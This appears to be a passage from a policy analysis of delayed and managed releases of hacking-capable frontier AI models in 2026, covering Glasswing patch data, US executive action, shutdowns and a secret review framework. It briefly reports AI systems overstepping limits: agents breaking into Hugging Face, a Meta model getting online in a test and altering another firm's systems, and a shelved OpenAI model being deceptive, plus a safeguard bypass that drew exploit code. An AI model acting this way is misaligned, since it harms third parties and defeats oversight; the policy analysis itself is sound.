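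By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release.

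Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported the flaws to the projects' maintainers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the May totals for flaws of every severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives September totals based on Anthropic's public ledger.

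| Stage | High or critical severity, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

Most flaws did not reach the maintainers in this period. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually had to reproduce it, judge how serious it was and check that nobody had already fixed it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

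In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release the details outsiders would need to check its claims. But the low patching rate comes from the open-source scans. Anthropic gave no total for its partners' repairs, and Mozilla's 271 repairs suggest that at least some partners fixed most of what they found.

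Who owns the code seems to greatly affect how many flaws get patched. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched the public tool Claude Security, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, far more than maintainers had patched in open-source projects after reports from the stronger model. The comparison is rough, because the public tool had a different group of users and Anthropic did not say how serious those flaws were. But Anthropic convincingly attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs had to go through an outside volunteer.

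Garrity, of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found other reasons to treat the totals with care. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. For 18 of the flaws, a fix existed before Anthropic reported them, so those fixes can't be credited to Glasswing.

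The nine weeks were also shorter than the 90 days that the software industry usually allows for repairing a reported flaw. Even for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and users would then have needed time to install the repair. However, Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the dangerous abilities restricted after the release.

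Anthropic also used the time, doubling the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch. During a delay, the developer can make the eventual release safer even if no hospital has repaired its systems. The theories of attackers and defenders leave out this benefit.

### Executive Order 14409 and earlier testing agreements

The US government had been testing models before release for almost two years. In August 2024 the body now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require the test results to be published and did not include every frontier developer. The agreements also gave CAISI no power to postpone a launch.

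Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, as published in the Federal Register, gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified hacking test. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers and the government choose early users together.

The order's 30-day government review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer could give Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, to officials for 30 days and then to selected partners for three months before releasing it publicly, and still follow the order. Many accounts shorten the rule in a misleading way. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* described a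 government review 30 days before public release.

The order also aims to speed up repairs by telling agencies to create a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers are least likely to select these defenders on their own. But the Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. This is a smaller version of the theft risk that a weights archive would create.

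### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

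The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models, including older Claude models and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the shutdown did not stop foreign attackers from getting anything described in the report, because they had several substitutes for the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials might have feared that the same method would unlock something worse. Anthropic replied that the method worked only on a narrow set of mostly harmless requests, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities in general. It also argued that the industry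 could hardly launch anything if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening talks as work to ensure that the model was in "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had promised the government more early access, technical staff and computing power for testing.

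Some of the people who lost access were defenders, whom restrictions are supposed to help. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive work, and even the American partners lost it for two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. An order based on nationality would have excluded foreign defenders even if Anthropic had been able to enforce it precisely, and much of the world's important software has maintainers in several countries.

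The main lesson for customers was that a government could cut off access to a supplier without warning. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models whose availability is uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might need controls on foreign employees and on any internal system that automatically sends data to a restricted model. The direct disruption was probably limited, since customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5.

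The disruption also continued after the shutdown ended. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests and sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained about blocked questions in basic biology and restrictions on coding. The article discloses that one of its contributors sits on Amazon's board. It also argues that countries which see the US government cut off leading models have a strong reason to build their own or find another supplier. This is plausible, but nineteen days is too short to observe either response.

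Rivals' gains are just as hard to measure. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 throughout the shutdown, but the government soon restricted OpenAI's newer model too. Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. Even if downloads of open-weight models rose sharply that month, nobody could tell from the total whether people were replacing Fable 5 or just trying GLM-5.2.

### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

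OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners from 26 June because the government had asked it to. It also shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI objected to the process, writing that it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners, but hoped that cooperating would lead to a general launch within weeks.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had permission to release the model (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

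The official's account fits the text of the executive order, but the government proposed the limits and OpenAI had objected to them. A registry that recorded only the legal basis for a delay would list this one as voluntary, so it would also need to record who requested the delay.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, about as long as it takes to patch one serious flaw in open-source software, going by Anthropic's average. That gave partners little time to protect anybody. The preview was probably more useful as a test of OpenAI's safeguards, because the company wanted to know whether they blocked legitimate work as well as attacks. OpenAI had already judged that GPT-5.6 was below the company's highest level of hacking risk, which makes the case for restricting it weaker than the case for restricting Mythos Preview.

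### The framework that the public cannot read

On 4 August White House staff presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they were working largely from memory. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

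Outsiders know about the framework from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk, but that the document does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. During the government's 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials wanted models that were almost ready for release, not early versions.

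The limit on employee access could be important because most registration rules ignore internal use. But it applies only to models the company chooses to submit, and only during the review. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, months before any such model would have been nearly ready for sale.

Advocates of both stricter and lighter AI regulation criticised the secrecy of the review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both comments appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework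 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published.

Smaller developers complain that companies that did not attend the meeting can't tell whether their next model is covered or how long a review might last, while their largest competitors can plan for both. The executive order itself keeps only the test of hacking ability classified.

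The administration's defenders said the document was secret for national security reasons and because it keeps changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). National security justifies hiding the test questions, because a developer could train its model to look weak on them and an enemy could learn what officials fear. It doesn't explain why the length of a review or the appeals process must be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction in the report.

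In De Mooy's more detailed alternative, AI developers could get a public threshold for review. American export controls have long published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's own methods classified. She would also let a model's release go ahead automatically when the review period expires, unless officials cite a legal power to stop it and give their reasons in writing. Automatic release follows the same principle as making openness the default in a weights archive.

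She also wrote that the administration had reportedly told CAISI, days after the June order, to stop publishing its assessments. But CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. If the report is accurate, the instruction may have covered only American models, which would leave the public better informed about foreign models than about the ones most Americans use.

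### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI shelved

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of the training for GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its models. OpenAI explained that a model with advanced hacking skills could do harm inside the company as well as after release. The pause came before the model was finished, so a rule that measures delay from a model's completion would not count it.

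GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for hacking. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported on 3 September that businesses would get it first so that they could fix flaws in their systems. OpenAI itself chose to give defenders this early access, but businesses are a much larger group than the first Glasswing partners, which makes leaks harder to prevent.

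OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI did so because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The model was reportedly more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was given. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

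This delay was a response to the model's own behaviour, and apparently not to an outside threat or government request. Giving hospitals time to patch their networks would not have fixed the problem. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost perhaps a month or two of improvement. OpenAI lost more, since it had paid for a model that it could not sell. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that the company took its tests seriously, but outsiders can't check whether another developer would have released the same model.

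A registry that requires filing only before public release would not list GPT-6.1. Researchers who want to know why models fail such tests might learn more from GPT-6.1 than from most released models, but an archive that opens a model's weights a fixed time after customers first get access would never open the weights of GPT-6.1.

### The case for and against managed access

Restricting a model to selected users is often called managed access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports this approach but argues that developers and governments have concentrated on keeping models away from attackers and done too little to help defenders use them. Ee and Kraprayoon are not neutral about the idea, since they proposed something very like Glasswing in 2025.

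They worry most that the organisations in greatest danger are the least able to use a head start. Apple can give a new model to a large security team. A water company may have nobody who can connect the model to its old control systems, test the results and apply a repair without stopping the pumps. Patches can also do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

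Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for three further steps: choosing which defenders need help first, building tools that suit them, and sending engineers to install the tools. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on software to find and repair flaws in hospital systems, with copies of hospital networks for safe testing. Glasswing's results support the general argument, because reports piled up when there weren't enough people to deal with them. But the results don't show that slower discovery would have been better. Attackers can still find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

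How governments and companies have chosen recipients is the hardest part of restricted releases to defend. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations, with no published criteria for choosing them. Keeping the criteria secret mainly protects the people who choose, although withholding the names of recipients may protect those organisations from thieves. Refused applicants can't correct a mistake, and a well-connected company might get a valuable commercial advantage in the name of security. The first Glasswing group consisted largely of big American firms, which makes sense for protecting the most widely used software quickly, but much less sense for protecting the places where an attack would hurt people most.

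A frontier model that can break into networks is usually also better at programming, medicine and research, so delaying its release withholds those uses from everyone without access. Filters are an alternative. Those on Fable 5 block hacking requests and leave most other abilities available. Filters also refuse some legitimate requests, and people do get around them. For closed models, they still look like a better long-term answer than withholding the whole model, with managed access until the filters are good enough. Anthropic did roughly this between April and June.

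Filters can't replace managed access in this way for an open-weight model, so access has to stay restricted until defenders have adapted or the public can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

### Whether reviews should include open-weight models

The White House framework excludes open-weight models. It reportedly also contains a sentence to prevent anyone from using the framework to restrict open models after release. The day after the August meeting, the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

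MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that excluding open-weight models from the review makes no sense. His best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 was supposed to have no internet access during a test, but it got online through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that model from review under the framework as sources describe it.

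Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards before running the worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues recommend. That is one reply to the objection that testing these safeguards is pointless if users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too.

A ban on a dangerous open model is also hard to enforce. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would therefore deter ordinary businesses and careless users. It would do little against a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that already has a copy, and these attackers could do the most with it. He accepts that the rest of the enforcement would require cooperation with other countries, especially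 China.

Some developers of open models also fear the exclusion. Nolan reports concern that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Other developers expect to benefit because they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders. Both could happen if cautious customers such as banks choose reviewed models and small firms choose cheap open ones.

The case for including open-weight models in a review seems strong when the review comes before publication, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. But an American review can delay only developers who want American customers or partners enough to submit. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model first, delaying Muse Spark 1.2 mostly gives users fewer suppliers to choose from.

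### Comparisons that could have been made

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the delay. Mozilla might have found many of its 271 flaws with another new model. Nine weeks without a wave of attacks would not show that the delay prevented one, because criminals might have used Mythos Preview to attack in April or might have needed until August to learn to use it.

Before-and-after comparisons don't isolate the effect of a restriction, because several things changed at once. Within six weeks in June and July, the government shut down Fable 5, restricted GPT-5.6 and released both, while Z.AI and Moonshot launched new models. The cases also differ in ways that affect the result. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, so attacks might have risen after its release even if the restriction had worked perfectly.

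Glasswing accidentally created a better comparison. About 50 organisations joined in April and about 150 more were announced in June, so the first group had the model for eight weeks before the second. If Anthropic had records from both groups, researchers could compare how each organisation's repairs changed when it gained access. Comparing the groups' total repairs would be misleading, because the first group consisted of leading firms with large security teams.

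The queue of open-source flaws offers researchers an even better chance to test whether earlier reports lead to earlier installed repairs and fewer attacks. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting for disclosure and could not report them all at once. It could have reported the most urgent first and the rest in random order, without making anyone wait longer on average than they already did.

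A registry could make such studies routine if developers and officials kept these records for every delayed model.

| Record | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dates of completion, government access, partner access, public service and download, with a hash for each version | How long each group waited, and for which model |
| Who asked for the delay, the stated reason, and every extension | Whether delays requested by governments differ from those developers choose |
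| Organisations that applied for early access, including those refused, and the criteria | Whether similar organisations did worse without the model |
| Dates on which defenders found, reported, repaired and installed a fix for each flaw | Where the work slowed down, and how much protection existed when the window closed |
| Attempts at misuse, blocked requests, and harmless requests blocked by mistake | Whether filters achieved as much as withholding the model |
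| The best substitutes at each date, tested on the ability that caused the concern | Whom the delay could have slowed |
| Customer numbers by country and sector before, during and after a restriction | Whether customers waited, switched supplier or moved to open-weight models |
| Models that the developer finished but never released | Whether safety tests stop launches, and why |

Some of these records would be dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive during a restriction. Attackers could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws, and thieves could use a list of recipients to choose targets. Officials could keep these records confidential during the restriction and publish most of them afterwards, once repairs are widely installed. However, customers and smaller developers need to know the dates, the reason for the delay and the selection criteria during the delay.
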